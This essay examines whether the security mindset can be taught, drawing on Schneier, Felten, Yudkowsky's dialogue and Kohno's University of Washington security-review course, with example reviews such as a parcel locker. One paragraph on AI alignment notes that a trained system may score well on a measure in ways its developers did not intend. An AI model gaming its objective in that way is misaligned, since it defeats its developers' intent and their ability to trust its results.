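# Whether the security mindset can be taught

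## The security mindset and what it would mean to teach it

The security mindset is the habit of noticing how a system could fail or be misused, without being asked to check. People in computer security prize it in their colleagues, and professional bodies now say a computing degree should develop it. Security experts disagree about whether it can be taught.

The usual illustration is a story the cryptographer Bruce Schneier told in *The Security Mindset* (2008) about opening an ant farm with a friend. The box held no ants, only a card on which the buyer wrote an address so that the manufacturer could mail some. The friend was surprised that ants could come by mail, but Schneier was interested that the company would send a tube of live ants to any address he wrote down.

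Nobody had asked Schneier to look for a weakness in the toy, and that is essential to the definition. He writes that good security professionals "just can't help" noticing how they might steal from a shop when they walk into it, or trying to work out how to vote twice when they vote. He had the same reaction to SmartWater, a liquid containing a code unique to its owner, who paints it on valuables to prove they are his. Schneier's first thought was to paint his own on somebody else's valuables and then call the police.

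Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, replied in *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a post on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). He starts with an obvious objection to the ant story, that a stray tube of ants does little harm. Felten says people with the mindset still find it irritating and remember it in case it matters later. He calls such cases "harmless failures", meaning that an adversary can cause an odd result that does no direct damage. He considers an interest in them another hallmark of the mindset, because a clever adversary can often combine several of them into something dangerous.

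His example was the domain donotreply.com. Companies that send automatic email and don't want replies often use a made-up return address, and many had picked one at that domain without owning it. The replies went to the domain's owner, Chet Faliszek, who had bought it as a lark in 2000, according to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Ain't Nobody's Business But My Own* (2008), which retells a Washington Post story by Brian Krebs. The replies included financial mail from Capital One and Merrill Lynch, a bank's network diagrams and data on its vulnerabilities, and messages from the US Department of Homeland Security.

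Felten sees two ways the senders could have avoided this. They could have thought hard about what might arrive at the address and realised that some of it was sensitive. Or they could have decided that no good would come of sending mail to a stranger's domain, and used another address without working out the harm. Following that simple rule also protects people who would not have foreseen the danger.

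Felten assumes that the senders had noticed the stray replies and judged them harmless. A commenter under his post thought it more likely that they had never considered that anyone might reply, since the address was itself an instruction not to. The commenter's explanation is more troubling for a teacher, because a rule of caution takes only a minute to state but helps only people who notice the flaw.

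The same mistake turned up again more than a decade later. KrebsOnSecurity (2021) reports that in November 2020 the security researcher Abraham Vegh was inspecting an email from his bank when he saw a reference to defaultinstitution.com. Plenty of people had presumably seen that address before him, but nobody had registered the domain. Vegh bought it for a few dollars. The mail he then received included notices to bank customers with their names, transfer amounts and the last four digits of their account numbers. Fiserv, a $15 billion supplier of banking software, had used the domain as a placeholder in some of its products, and it was still in the automatic emails of five clients.

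Schneier distinguishes the security mindset from ordinary engineering because engineers think about how to make things work, while the security mindset is about how to make them fail. One commenter under Felten's post disagreed, arguing that good engineers think about failure constantly and that human adversaries and random faults call for the same methods. Another commenter gave an example in which a designer could correctly calculate the risk of an accident and still miss an attack. A program marks the beginning and end of an attachment with a random string of 32 bytes. The chance that the same string occurs inside the attachment by accident is practically nil, so a programmer can reasonably ignore it. But if the program builds the string from the machine's identifier, the time of day and a counter, anyone who knows those can predict the string and plant it in a file, raising the odds of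 a clash to perhaps one in a hundred or higher.

Educators often speak of adversarial thinking instead. *Cybersecurity Curricula 2017*, a set of guidelines for degree courses from a joint task force of four computing societies, describes it as thought that "considers the potential actions of the opposing force working against the desired result". Young and Krishnamurthi (2021) start from this definition in *Early Post-Secondary Student Performance of Adversarial Thinking*. They prefer the term to the popular "thinking like a hacker", which divides people into hackers and everyone else, because anyone can think adversarially at one moment and not at the next.

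Adversarial thinking is therefore broader than the security mindset, because it includes thinking done on request as well as by habit. A student who answers the question "how could someone abuse this website?" is thinking adversarially, but even an excellent answer doesn't show whether the student would have thought to ask it. Prompted performance is how well people find flaws when told to look, and unprompted noticing is finding flaws when nobody has mentioned security. The ant farm and Vegh's email are both examples of unprompted noticing, whereas exams almost inevitably measure prompted performance.

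### Innate, rare and hard to teach

Young and Krishnamurthi quote the security researcher Fred Schneider, who asks whether adversarial thinking can be taught at all or is "an innate skill that only some can develop". The question combines the claims that people are born with the ability, that few have it, and that teaching does little to spread it. None of these claims implies the others, though discussions of the security mindset often treat them as if they did.

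Whether an ability is innate is a separate question from whether it is rare. Colour vision is innate, and nearly everybody has it. Some competitors at memory championships can learn 300 random words in 15 minutes without a mistake, which is very rare, but as *Hippocampal–caudate nucleus interactions support exceptional memory performance* notes, the competitors credit their performance mainly to the method of loci, a technique known since ancient Greece. The user imagines walking a familiar route and leaving an item at each landmark, then mentally walks the route again to collect them.

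Memory champions also show that a rare skill need not be hard to teach. According to *Enhancing Organizational Memory Through Virtual Memoryscapes*, they have neither exceptional intellects nor unusual brains, and unskilled people can memorise dozens of items the first time they try the champions' method. The skill seems to be rare mostly because few people bother to practise. A common ability can also be hard to teach. Every speaker has a native accent, but an adult who moves abroad will struggle to acquire another, even with a good teacher.

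The accent also shows that something can be hard to teach without being innate, since no one is born with it. The best example of something that may be partly innate and still teachable is absolute pitch, the ability to name a musical note on hearing it alone. *Learning fast and accurate absolute pitch judgment in adulthood* cites an estimate that as few as one person in 10,000 has it. It runs in families, and researchers have widely held that it requires both a genetic predisposition and musical training in early childhood. Yet in *Absolute pitch can be learned by some adults*, Van Hedger, Heald and Nusbaum (2019) trained some adults to the level of people who genuinely have absolute pitch within eight weeks, and the best learner still had the ability four months later. This result covers only some adults, and inheritance may well influence who learns quickly. But the ability's rarity and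 tendency to run in families were not strong evidence that adults could not learn it, although they had seemed to be.

The three claims have different consequences for someone staffing a team. If an ability is hard to teach, it makes sense to hire people who already have it. Its rarity determines only how many candidates the employer must test. Whether it is innate matters little, except as a hint about how well training will work.

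Face recognition is a case where selection makes sense. Dunn, Towler and colleagues (2023), in *Selecting police super-recognisers*, start from evidence that individual differences in this ability are stable over time and heritable. They gave three standardised tests to 1,600 Australian police officers and recruited 38 of them for ten further tests, where the group did 20% better than controls. The method depended on having good tests of face recognition. An employer selecting for the security mindset would need a good test of it, and would also need to know that the mindset resists teaching. Schneier believes it is much harder to teach than technical knowledge, though he leaves open how much of it is innate.

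The same choice comes up in AI alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. A system trained to score well on some measure may do so in a way its developers never had in mind, and a more capable system can find more such ways. A safety method that works in the cases its inventor thought of may therefore fail in the cases that matter. Some alignment researchers conclude that the field needs people who habitually look for flaws in plans, including their own, and they differ on whether to train such people or search for them.

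### Four things "it can be taught" might mean

Someone who says that the security mindset can be taught could be making any of these claims:

1. People can find flaws when someone asks them to.
2. Instruction makes them better at it.
3. After instruction, they look for flaws when nobody has asked.
4. They do so on kinds of system that the instruction never covered.

A researcher would test each of them differently, and evidence for one can be worth very little for another.

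The claim that people can find flaws when asked is hardly a claim about teaching, since all it takes is a question. Schneier grants it when he writes that anyone can exercise the mindset by trying to see the world as an attacker would. The claim is still worth establishing, because if beginners do well as soon as someone asks, then they lack something other than ability the rest of the time.

To show that instruction helps, a study needs to measure students before and after the course, and preferably compare them with a group that took a different course. Even then, the result may be modest. In the American Federation of Teachers' *How Can Educators Teach Critical Thinking?* (2020), the psychologist Daniel Willingham describes students who learned principles for weighing evidence as part of a psychology class and then beat a control group on a test of weighing psychological evidence. He doubts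 that this should surprise anyone, because the teacher had told the students that the strategy suited this type of problem and had made them practise it before the test.

Research on the teaching of thinking suggests that people who learn a skill may not go on to use it unasked. A chapter from the National Academies Press reports that when training in a strategy works, it often does so within a few lessons, sometimes with little more than an instruction to use the strategy. But the same people often fail to use it on later occasions. A security course could easily have the same result, with students improving quickly in class but noticing no more outside it than they did before.

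In the Harvard Gazette's *What Makes a Thinker* (2011), David Perkins, who studied thinking at Harvard's Project Zero, names three requirements for good thinking: being alert to the moments that call for it, caring enough to work the matter out, and having the ability. He and his colleagues found that the biggest obstacle was a lack of alertness. People "didn't notice the little anomalies", he says, or notice that the other side of a case was missing. The ants card is an anomaly of this kind.

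*Intelligence in the Wild*, a review of research by Perkins and colleagues, argues that everyday behaviour depends a good deal on what people are disposed to do with their abilities, because everyday life, unlike a carefully framed test, does not tell them exactly what intellectual task to attempt. The review finds that these dispositions are stable traits and that they help to explain performance beyond what aptitude explains. Their stability is some evidence that a course cannot instil the security mindset, but it is weak evidence, since a trait can stay the same for years simply because nobody has tried to change it. The research was also not about security.

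The last claim concerns transfer, which means applying what someone learned on one kind of problem to a different kind. A person can have transfer without unprompted noticing, or the reverse. A bank clerk who has learned to spot forged cheques may examine every cheque by habit and never wonder who has a key to the back door. A student of web security might do well on an unfamiliar voting machine, but only if somebody says "find the flaw". Schneier's reaction to the ants needed both, because nobody had prompted him and an ant farm is very different from cryptography. The mindset as he describes it is therefore the most demanding of the four possible aims of a course.

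One goal of the official guidelines, *Computer Science Curricula 2023*, is that all computer science graduates "apply a security mindset to their daily activities" (ACM, 2024). ACM, the largest professional society in computing, issued the guidelines with two other bodies. Developing the mindset is the first of seven core topics in a unit on the foundations of security, which gets one hour of its own and seven that it shares with other parts of the degree. Departments might judge success by sample outcomes such as whether students can evaluate a system for possible attacks by an adversary, but a student can do that well when asked without ever having done it unprompted.

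## The view that the mindset is a rare disposition

Bruce Schneier is usually cited for the view that a few people have the security mindset and the rest can hardly learn it, but his statements are mixed. In the 2008 essay about the ant farm, he says he has often speculated about how much of the mindset is innate. He answers only with a comparison, saying it is "far easier to teach someone domain expertise", such as cryptography or safecracking, than the mindset. He then praises a University of Washington course that tried to teach the mindset, and predicts that teaching it to designers will "go a long way" toward making future systems more secure.

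Schneier came closest to calling the mindset inborn two months later, when he wrote in *The Ethics of Vulnerability Research* that it "may be something you're born with or not". He was defending people who look for flaws in other people's software, and much of his defence is about training. He says that looking for vulnerabilities "nurtures that mindset", and that people who have it still need to find them "again and again and again". When someone shows him a security design by a stranger, he first asks what the designer has broken, because anyone can design a system that they can't break themselves. But a record of broken systems reflects practice as well as any gift.

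By 2012 Schneier was passing on other people's attempts to teach the security mindset. His *Teaching the Security Mindset* describes an exam that two professors set in a cyberwarfare course. With little warning, they told 20 students to write down the first 100 digits of pi from memory. The professors expected everyone to cheat and said they would fail anyone they caught, but they caught nobody. One student hid the answers in Mandarin. Another wrote the digits on blank paper beforehand and handed that in. A third memorised ten digits and made up the rest, guessing correctly that nobody would check them all.

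So every student in that class could think like an attacker when told to. But they were not a random sample, and one commenter guessed that most students have already cheated or seen someone cheat before they reach university. Alan Kaminsky, a computer science professor, complained in the comments that the professors had "not a shred of data" showing that the exercise taught anything. He wanted them to wait a year, ask 20 students who had done the exercise and 20 who had not to build a secure system, and compare the results. Another reader replied that almost any single lesson, in any subject, would fail such a test. Kaminsky's experiment would also measure how well students build a secure system when asked, rather than whether they notice flaws without being asked.

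Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia, agrees with Schneier about what is hard to teach. In *Security Think* (2011), he argues that cryptography, firewalls and passwords are the easy part of a security education. Securing a whole system is harder to teach because real systems are complex, each one is different, and their owners rarely publish the full design for a class to study. He considers "thinking like a bad guy" even harder to teach. He asks how to teach students to see that two independent components together create a vulnerability, or to sense which component is fragile.

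Bellovin's example comes from a shopping trip. A large chain store kept its router bits, which are small and expensive, in a locked rack. The staff couldn't find the key, so one of them cut the plastic open with a knife. Bellovin paid at a self-service till and declined a bag, so he bypassed the device that switches off the anti-theft tag. The alarm went off as he left, and everyone ignored it. He counts several failures, then points out that the system as a whole may be fine if the thefts cost less than a fix.

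Nobody had asked Bellovin to audit the shop, so he was noticing security problems unprompted, as Schneier describes. But Bellovin never suggests that people are born with this habit. He complains that courses spend too little time on how to think about security, and that they train specialists when they should be training the ordinary developers who create most of the holes. This suggests he thinks more than a gifted few can learn to think this way.

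### Ordinary paranoia and deep security

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the fullest case that the security mindset is a rare talent. He is a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment nonprofit, which published his fictional dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* in 2017. The dialogue is between Coral, a computer security professional, and Amber, a philanthropist who doubts that security is so different from the rest of programming.

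Coral sorts people into three groups. "Happy innocents" picture how their system will work and don't ask how it might fail. People with "ordinary paranoia" imagine attacks and try to block each one. A smaller group also has "deep security", which means they guard against mistakes in their own assumptions.

Coral illustrates the difference with a file of passwords. An ordinary paranoid worries that an attacker will read the file, so he hides it in a protected part of the disk. Amber proposes encrypting it as well and hiding the key somewhere else. Coral objects that the computer can still recover the passwords, so an attacker may be able to trick it into doing so. Adding more keys won't help much, because an attacker who can read the file and the first key can probably read the others the same way. The deeper solution is to store only a one-way hash of each password, so that the designer no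 longer has to assume that nobody can read the file. A one-way hash is a scrambled version that the computer can calculate from the password but can't feasibly turn back into it. At login, the computer hashes what the user types and compares the result with the stored hash.

Coral bluntly tells Amber that "many people, possibly including you, will prove unable to think in this way". She is harsher about the happy innocents, who don't ask how their system might fail until somebody prompts them, "and even then they can't do it". Her example is the inventor of a hopeless amateur cipher who, when asked what could go wrong, says that anyone who loses the password will lose the data forever because his encryption is too strong.

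Coral's claim goes well beyond Schneier's view that anyone can take the attacker's view by trying. It is about how people perform when prompted, so a researcher can test it by asking people to find flaws and counting how many fail.

Coral also hedges a good deal. When Amber asks whether such people can't or won't, Coral answers that talent "vastly benefits from training and practice", and that those who fail may have the right wiring but be afraid to let go of their mental anchors. She recommends classes in attacking everyday systems for teaching ordinary paranoia, and mentions the pi exam. She offers one exercise for the deeper skill, but says beforehand that it probably won't work.

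The learner writes down why she believes a system is safe, then rewrites each statement until it mentions only neutral facts and no hoped-for outcome. Coral would replace the hope that nobody can guess the password with two beliefs, that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy (about 10¹⁵ equally likely possibilities) and that no attacker gets more than a trillion (10¹²) tries. If both are true, the attacker's chance of guessing a password is roughly one in a thousand. To support the limit on tries, Coral suggests that the system enforces a second between attempts, that the attacker gives up within a month, and that he opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. Those limits allow just under 800 billion tries. At each stage the learner asks whether she really believes what she has written.

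Amber gets stuck halfway through the exercise, and Coral tells her not to conclude from one failure that she will never manage it. Coral says "I'm wildly guessing it might" train deep security. Yudkowsky ends by hoping that it will help people who already have good ordinary paranoia and "some fairly mysterious innate talents".

### From involuntary noticing to a rare disposition

Put together, the argument for a rare disposition goes like this:

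1. Experts notice flaws involuntarily.
2. Most engineers don't notice them.
3. Instruction rarely changes that.
4. So the mindset is a disposition, which few people have and courses can't supply.

This argument is fairly good on its face. If noticing flaws took only technical knowledge, the many engineers who have that knowledge would notice them. If it took only effort, experts would have to try. Coral adds that if a handful of maxims could turn people into good security designers, the Internet would look very different. However, each of these three observations has another explanation.

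Long practice also makes noticing involuntary. A literate adult can't look at a street sign without reading it, and nobody is born able to read. In the comments on *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, an Israeli reader describes a habit much like Schneier's in shops. The reader says that Israelis who pass a guard on the way into a store often think about how they could have smuggled a bomb past him, and joke about it with the people around them. The reader attributes this to the many stories they hear about such attacks, and believes the stories have made Israelis slightly more alert to security, at least where terrorism is concerned. This is one person's impression, but if it is right, hearing the stories was enough to make people notice weaknesses unprompted, even though nobody had selected them for that ability. The habit may not have carried over to anything except bombs.

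People who enjoy breaking things are also more likely to go into security, so security professionals would be an unusual group even if training did nothing. The effects of self-selection and training are hard to separate. For example, graduates of the degree programme where Wolff (2018) teaches often report that they got more out of security clubs and competitions than out of their coursework. Competitions may provide practice that lectures don't, or the students who join clubs may be the ones who would have become good anyway.

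Both could be true, since people practise what they enjoy. John Maxwell, another commenter on the dialogue, suggests that someone who enjoys finding flaws will be motivated to look for them in any system. If so, the rare trait would be a taste more than an ability, which would still be a problem for teachers, but a different one from a lack of talent.

Schneier's claim is also weak evidence because it is hard to disprove. He says that security professionals can't help noticing flaws, "at least the good ones", so a defender of the claim could dismiss any professional who has to make an effort as not one of the good ones.

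### Whether good engineers already have it

The observation that most engineers don't notice flaws is based largely on the state of their products. Schneier lists voting machines, medical devices, ID cards and internet protocols, and says their designers are so busy making them work that they don't notice how they might fail. But being busy could explain this without any difference in disposition.

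Maxwell gives two examples from companies where he worked. One had suffered a major data breach just before he joined. It hired expensive consultants to review its code, but it set up no security team and skipped one of the most basic steps that would have prevented the same flaw from recurring. The other had a security team, but an engineer there used the standard print function on a web page instead of the one that makes user input safe, and an attacker compromised the site. Someone could have caught the mistake by searching the code for every use of the standard function, but nobody had done so. Finding these flaws required no unusual way of thinking. Maxwell thinks the companies had little incentive to look, and he quotes Schneier's own view that software vendors can improve security but have little interest in doing so.

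Maxwell makes a similar guess about Heartbleed, a notorious flaw in widely used encryption software. He suspects that a competent programmer who was shown the relevant code and told it contained a vulnerability would find the flaw, given some time. He thinks the bug probably lasted because nobody had looked at that section diligently. If so, programmers already had the ability to find it but lacked a reason to look there.

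Others deny that the mindset is special. One commenter on Felten's post at Princeton CITP, who insisted that good engineers already think about failure, added that he models failures as deliberate attacks, even when there is no attacker, because he considers that the best way to do the job. Kenneth Belva also took issue with Schneier in his essay *The Misleading Nature of Schneier's Security Mindset*. A course reading list, *The Security Mindset and Threat Modeling*, includes the essay alongside Yudkowsky's dialogue. Financial Cryptography's *Security is a subset of Reliability* (2008) goes furthest, arguing that security cannot be a separate discipline and that the engineers who do it best start from the customer and the product.

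Coral has a good answer to part of this. She imagines a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs, and supposes that 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. Random inputs arriving at a billion a second wouldn't hit a bad one before the end of the universe, but an adversary who understands the program may be able to work one out. An engineer who has only worried about accidents could therefore test a system thoroughly and still leave it open to attack.

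One of Felten's commenters gives a more everyday example. Suppose a computer refuses a request for a file slightly faster when the file doesn't exist than when the user isn't allowed to see it. A typical programmer would hardly see that as a fault, but an attacker can use the difference in timing to find out which secret files exist.

These examples show that security involves problems that other engineering doesn't, but not that it needs a different kind of person. An engineer who already models failures as attacks might need only a few cases like the slow refusal to start looking for more. Engineers have long learned about accidents in this way. Shostack + Friends Blog (2010) reproduces a passage reporting that the railway engineer Robert Stephenson thought older engineers got their most useful experience from failures in their own and other people's works. He wanted his profession's institution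 to record such accidents faithfully for younger members.

The objection is also weaker than it first appears, because it concerns only good engineers. Felten's commenter concedes that a lot of engineers don't deal with failure very well but calls this irrelevant, though it matters a great deal to a teacher or an employer. The commenter and Schneier both think that many working engineers fail to look for flaws, and they disagree mainly about whether to call the better ones good engineers or security people.

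### Whether teaching has failed

No one can say that instruction rarely produces the mindset without knowing that teachers have tried to teach it. Fred Schneider, a Cornell computer scientist, did not think they had. After asking whether adversarial thinking is innate, he wrote that the answer is "neither known nor aggressively being sought" (quoted in Hamman and Hopkinson, *Teaching Adversarial Thinking for Cybersecurity*, 2016). In *Cybersecurity Education in Universities* (2013), he complained that many academics who teach security were ignoring questions about what to teach and how.

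Three years later, the situation had barely improved. Hamman and Hopkinson found wide agreement that universities should teach adversarial thinking, but no commonly accepted definition of it. The 2013 guidelines for computer science degrees, which had attracted attention for their new emphasis on security, didn't explicitly mention adversarial thinking, and neither did the criteria the US National Security Agency used to recognise good security programmes. Hamman and Hopkinson blamed the vague definition, since a department can't easily set or test a learning outcome that nobody has specified.

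Few courses had seriously tried to teach the security mindset when Schneier and Bellovin called it hard to teach, so it would have looked unteachable even if it could be taught. Their opinion is still some evidence, because experienced people often know which parts of their work novices find difficult.

### What exam scores can show

Maxwell's main complaint about the dialogue was that Yudkowsky offered very little evidence for an innate quality. The most compelling evidence he found was Schneier's remark about domain expertise, but Schneier seemed to teach mostly in government and law, and Maxwell doubted that he had much experience to base the remark on. Maxwell had recently taken a computer security class, and he argued that if people either have security ability or lack it, the exam scores should have formed two peaks instead of the one they did.

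A rare talent could have a large effect on exam scores without producing the second peak that Maxwell was looking for. Suppose most of a class averages 60, with a standard deviation of 10, and one student in twenty belongs to a gifted group that averages 90 with the same standard deviation. If both groups follow a bell curve, the combined curve still has a single peak, with a slightly fatter tail on the right. In a class of ordinary size, chance would make the gifted group even harder to detect.

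The mindset could also be innate or rare without splitting people into two distinct groups. Height is strongly heritable and very tall people are rare, yet a chart of men's heights has one peak. Two peaks in the exam scores would not have proved Yudkowsky right either, because they could have separated students who had spent years in hacking competitions from those who hadn't. Maxwell says the class consisted of technical details about particular flaws and a list of general principles. An exam on that material mostly tests the domain expertise that Schneier considers easy to teach. Because students are answering set questions, it barely tests what they would notice without being asked.

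Maxwell is more convincing when he doubts that ordinary paranoia and deep security are separate abilities. He guesses that they lie on a continuum, and suspects that professionals pick up rules for finding flaws from the many examples they see. Coral partly agrees, granting that real-world categories are often fuzzy, but she still thinks that hashing passwords comes from a different kind of thinking than hiding keys does.

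His last objection is that the dialogue could harm people who want to improve, because it presents the mindset as a quality they either have or don't. Such harm wouldn't show whether the mindset is innate, and Maxwell gives no evidence that readers give up. Coral also warns that some readers who could learn the deeper skill will be too unsure of themselves to try. But she wants people with only ordinary paranoia to know that it may be beyond them, so that they ask an expert to check their work and then listen.

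## The view that it is a habit, and the course built on it

Tadayoshi Kohno, the professor whose course Schneier praised, agrees with him that the security mindset doesn't come naturally to most people. He said so in November 2007 in *How to think like a security professional*, a post on the public blog for CSE 484, his undergraduate computer security course at the University of Washington. But he told students who lacked the mindset not to worry, because the blog would help them develop it.

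Kohno's test for the mindset is how someone first reacts to an advertisement for an imaginary product, the Miracle Foo. Most people think it looks cool and can't wait to use it. A person with the mindset also thinks it's neat, but wonders whether somebody could subvert its security or privacy, and may already have an idea how. Kohno promised that his students would never again see a product advertisement without wondering what mischief an adversary could get up to. He was promising that they would do this without being prompted.

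He gave two reasons for teaching the mindset. Some of the technology in his lectures would be out of date in ten years, but students could apply a way of thinking to whatever replaced it. And engineers can ask for help with a problem only if they suspect there is one. In *Science Fiction Prototyping and Security Education*, Kohno and Johnson (2011) later made the second point about threat modelling, which means working out systematically who might attack a system and how. They point out that it only works if somebody realises that the system might need it.

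Kohno's goal is modest in that his graduates need to know when to call an expert, but don't need what Yudkowsky's character Coral calls deep security. He still accepts that the mindset is hard to acquire, and the syllabus in his lecture slides, *Computer Security and Privacy* (2009), describes it as the hardest part of the course. His main difference from those who consider it a rare disposition is that he treats it as a habit, which most students lack because they have never practised it.

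### The security review

The course's main exercise for building the habit was the security review, a short written analysis of an everyday product or place. Kohno had tried it in spring 2007 with an earlier class, which reviewed a future gaming device that would read players' brain waves. In winter 2008 he let students choose their own subjects, so they also had to find something worth reviewing.

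The University of Washington's *Example Security Review #4* page includes his instructions for that quarter. Students had to post an article or a thoughtful comment in each of the ten weeks. In each half of the quarter they owed at least one security review and one article on a current event, which had to explain why the event arose and what people could have done beforehand. A security review had seven parts:

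1. A summary of the technology in a paragraph or two, with any assumptions about how it works.
2. At least two assets, meaning things worth protecting, with a security goal for each.
3. At least two potential adversaries and the threats they pose.
4. At least two potential weaknesses.
5. Possible defences, including any that the system might already have.
6. An assessment of the risks, along with wider issues such as ethics.
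7. Conclusions.

Students didn't have to break into anything, and they could speculate about weaknesses as long as they said they were speculating. Kohno was strict about assumptions, so a student who guessed how the Miracle Foo worked had to admit to reviewing "something like the Miracle Foo". Two students could review the same product, but the second had to cite the first review and add something new, such as another way to attack the product.

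Kohno made the reviews public because he wanted students to write for readers in and outside the class who would learn from them. Students had to read each other's posts, and he warned that the exams might draw on them. Comments of one or two lines didn't count. A good comment might give counterexamples or raise an issue the author had missed. Publishing attacks can be dangerous, so the staff reserved the right to take down the details of a previously unknown flaw and revise the post with its author.

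The blog was designed to teach the hardest part of the course. According to Kohno's slides, it counted for 15% of the grade in 2009, while programming labs counted for 45%, textbook-style questions for 15% and the final exam for 25%.

### What students wrote about

The best-known review, the University of Washington's *Security Review* (2008), is about a Toyota dealership in Bellevue, near Seattle. A student's husband had taken their car in for repair, and she walked over to collect it. She had left her purse at home, so she had no identification. She gave the attendant her last name, and the attendant had someone bring the car round, although she had not dropped it off and the dealership's records listed only her husband's name.

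She then worked out how a thief could exploit this. He could stand near the counter in the morning and listen to customers giving their names, or try some common ones. He could also ride in the dealership's shuttle van, introduce himself to another passenger under a false name, and wait for the passenger to give his or her own.

Even so, she concluded that the dealership didn't need to change its policy. She reasoned that the theft would be discovered as soon as the owner arrived, the dealership could check its video recordings, and the police would look out for the number plate. She also cited a figure that two-thirds of the cars stolen in the United States are recovered, and noted that some states punish a first offence with up to 20 years in prison. Her conclusion is debatable, because by her own figure a third of stolen cars are never recovered, and asking to see a driving licence takes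 a few seconds. Schneier wondered about the dealership's liability and insurance, but he considered such quibbles a matter of domain expertise. He cared more that she had noticed the lax security and questioned it.

Nobody at the dealership had mentioned security to the student, and she writes that her mind was on a hundred other things. But she posted the review on 14 March, near the end of a quarter in which every student had to post a second review, so she may have been looking for a subject. The post doesn't show whether she would have noticed the same thing a year before the course or a year after it.

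Her willingness to leave the policy alone also helps answer an objection to the whole project. A commenter under Kohno's post about the Miracle Foo called it absurd to make the security mindset an integral part of engineering. He argued that trust is the most economical way for people to deal with each other, and that replacing it with suspicion would make life solitary, poor, nasty, brutish and short. But the student looked closely at a case of trust and decided it was worth keeping.

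Other students found their subjects in the news. One review on the University of Washington's *UW Computer Security Research and Course Blog* starts from a *New Scientist* article about a company that wanted to put microphones in airport lounges to detect passengers with suspicious coughs. Another is about Bank of America's one-time credit card numbers.

*UW CSE Resources*, a University of Washington student's post about attacks on the department's web services, describes an impromptu test of the class. The student emailed the class mailing list, said he was having trouble with his web server, and asked whether anyone could check that a page loaded. The page displayed a fake success message while a small frame at the bottom ran his attack. Nineteen classmates clicked the link. His explanation was that people don't generally think of a class mailing list as an adversarial place.

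This was a rare occasion on which students of the course met an unannounced attack, and a good number of them fell for it. It was hardly an experiment, though. Opening a classmate's link is usually sensible, and the nineteen clicks don't show how many other students grew suspicious.

### A parcel locker, reviewed

A review of a hypothetical parcel locker shows what the exercise trains. A bank of 50 lockers, 40 of them full, stands outside a supermarket. A courier scans a parcel, puts it in an empty locker and shuts the door. The system then texts a code to the recipient, who types it into a shared keypad to open that locker. In this example, the code is the only check and the keypad allows unlimited guesses, though real lockers may well be better designed.

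The obvious assets are the parcels, and the goal is that only a parcel's recipient, or someone the recipient has sent, can take it. A less obvious asset is the operator's record of collections, which needs to be accurate because the operator will rely on it when a customer complains that a parcel never arrived.

The most obvious adversary is a thief. Another is a housemate who sees the code appear on the recipient's phone. A third is a customer who collects an expensive camera and then claims that the locker was empty. Customers are easy to overlook because the system exists to serve them, but Kohno's slides list them among the possible adversaries, along with family members and ex-friends.

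One weakness is that the code both identifies the locker and proves the right to open it, so a thief can open a door by guessing any of the 40 codes in use. If codes have four digits, there are 10,000 possibilities, and each guess has a 1 in 250 chance of success. At five seconds a guess, he should expect to open a locker in about 20 minutes. With six digits, he would need about 34 hours. Another weakness is that the record shows only that somebody typed the right code and a door opened, not what was inside or who took it.

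The operator could freeze the keypad after five wrong guesses, but then a prankster could lock everybody out by entering wrong codes. Asking for the locker number as well as the code would be better, because the thief would then have to find the code for one particular door. That would take about seven hours on average, even with four-digit codes. A video camera would deter some thieves and might catch the lying customer walking away with a box.

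Kohno's slides give two ways to assess the risks. A student can multiply the value of an asset by the probabilities of the threat and the vulnerability, or rank each in words, from "very unlikely" to "very likely" for threats. With four-digit codes, guessing is a serious risk, because a thief can easily spend 20 minutes at a keypad at night. With six digits, guessing hardly matters. The housemate is more likely than the thief in either case, and longer codes won't stop him. The lying customer could cost the most of the three, since he risks little by trying.

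The review might conclude that the operator should use six-digit codes and then worry about people who get a code without guessing it. A student who started with only the thief in mind would probably have stopped at the longer code.

The format pushes the student past the first idea by requiring a second asset, a second adversary and a second weakness. But it also supplies all the questions. A student who has to list two weaknesses is given a hint that there are weaknesses to find, and someone who comes across a locker outside the course gets no such hint. Only choosing the locker as a subject requires anything like unprompted noticing, and even then the student has a deadline in mind.

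### From routine to habit

Kohno tries to build the habit through repetition. In his slides, he compares learning to think about security to learning a foreign language, which he says is best done by moving to the country and immersing yourself in it. He also asks students whether, when they pass a bank, they start to think about how they might break in. The University of Washington's *The Context for Security* told students in the 2010 course that they might soon be thinking about security while walking the dog, in the shower or at a movie.

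The idea is that students at first work through the questions because they have to, but after enough practice on familiar objects, the questions start to occur to them without the list. Familiar objects suit this because students keep coming across them outside class, and each one can serve as a reminder. Classmates also point out attacks that the author missed, so students learn how someone else looks at the same object.

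This is a plausible account of how a habit forms, and reading becomes automatic in much the same way. But research on thinking strategies gives a reason for doubt, since people who have learned a strategy often fail to use it later. Much therefore depends on how much practice students get, and the course required far less than the comparison with language implies. A student in 2008 had to post once a week for ten weeks, while someone who moves to France hears French all day for months.

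Later versions of the course required less practice, or at least less of it in public. In 2010 Kohno replaced the blog with a class forum, which he thought offered a better opportunity for discussion (University of Washington, *Moving to a Forum*). Students that year had to write one review, although in winter 2013 *Homework 1* required a second later in the quarter. By autumn 2018 students no longer had to post their reviews for others to read. This was a loss, because readers' comments were supposed to be part of the exercise. Students could still work in groups of three, so they had people to argue with.

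The course was still using the review in spring 2025. In the University of Washington's *CSE 484 / M584 Homework 1*, each student answers nine questions, worth a point each, and submits the answers privately. Two of the questions ask who benefits from the product and who suffers from it when it works as intended. The instructions still compare learning the security mindset to learning French by moving to France, but one or two homework assignments provide only a brief immersion.

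The course probably still assigned the security review in 2026. The University of Washington lab's teaching page, *Computer Security & Privacy Educational Resources and Modules*, says that the course often includes the assignment early in the quarter and sometimes repeats it with a different technology. The university's spring 2026 *Syllabus and Policies* lists two homework assignments worth 5% each but doesn't describe them. It also forbids students to use AI tools on graded work, a sensible rule for an exercise like the security review, where the practice matters more than the finished text.

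None of this establishes whether the habit forms. CSE 484 is an optional course for senior students, so its students chose to study security, and it had no comparison group of similar students who took something else. The published reviews are decent evidence that computing students can find plausible weaknesses in an ordinary object when prompted with seven headings to fill in, but they can't show how the same students would have done before the course.

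Posts students wrote when they no longer needed the credit would be better evidence. After the winter 2008 quarter, Kohno encouraged the class to keep contributing but warned outside readers, in the University of Washington's *Security Review*, to expect low activity for a while. A quiet blog wouldn't prove that students lacked the habit, because people notice many things they never write about.

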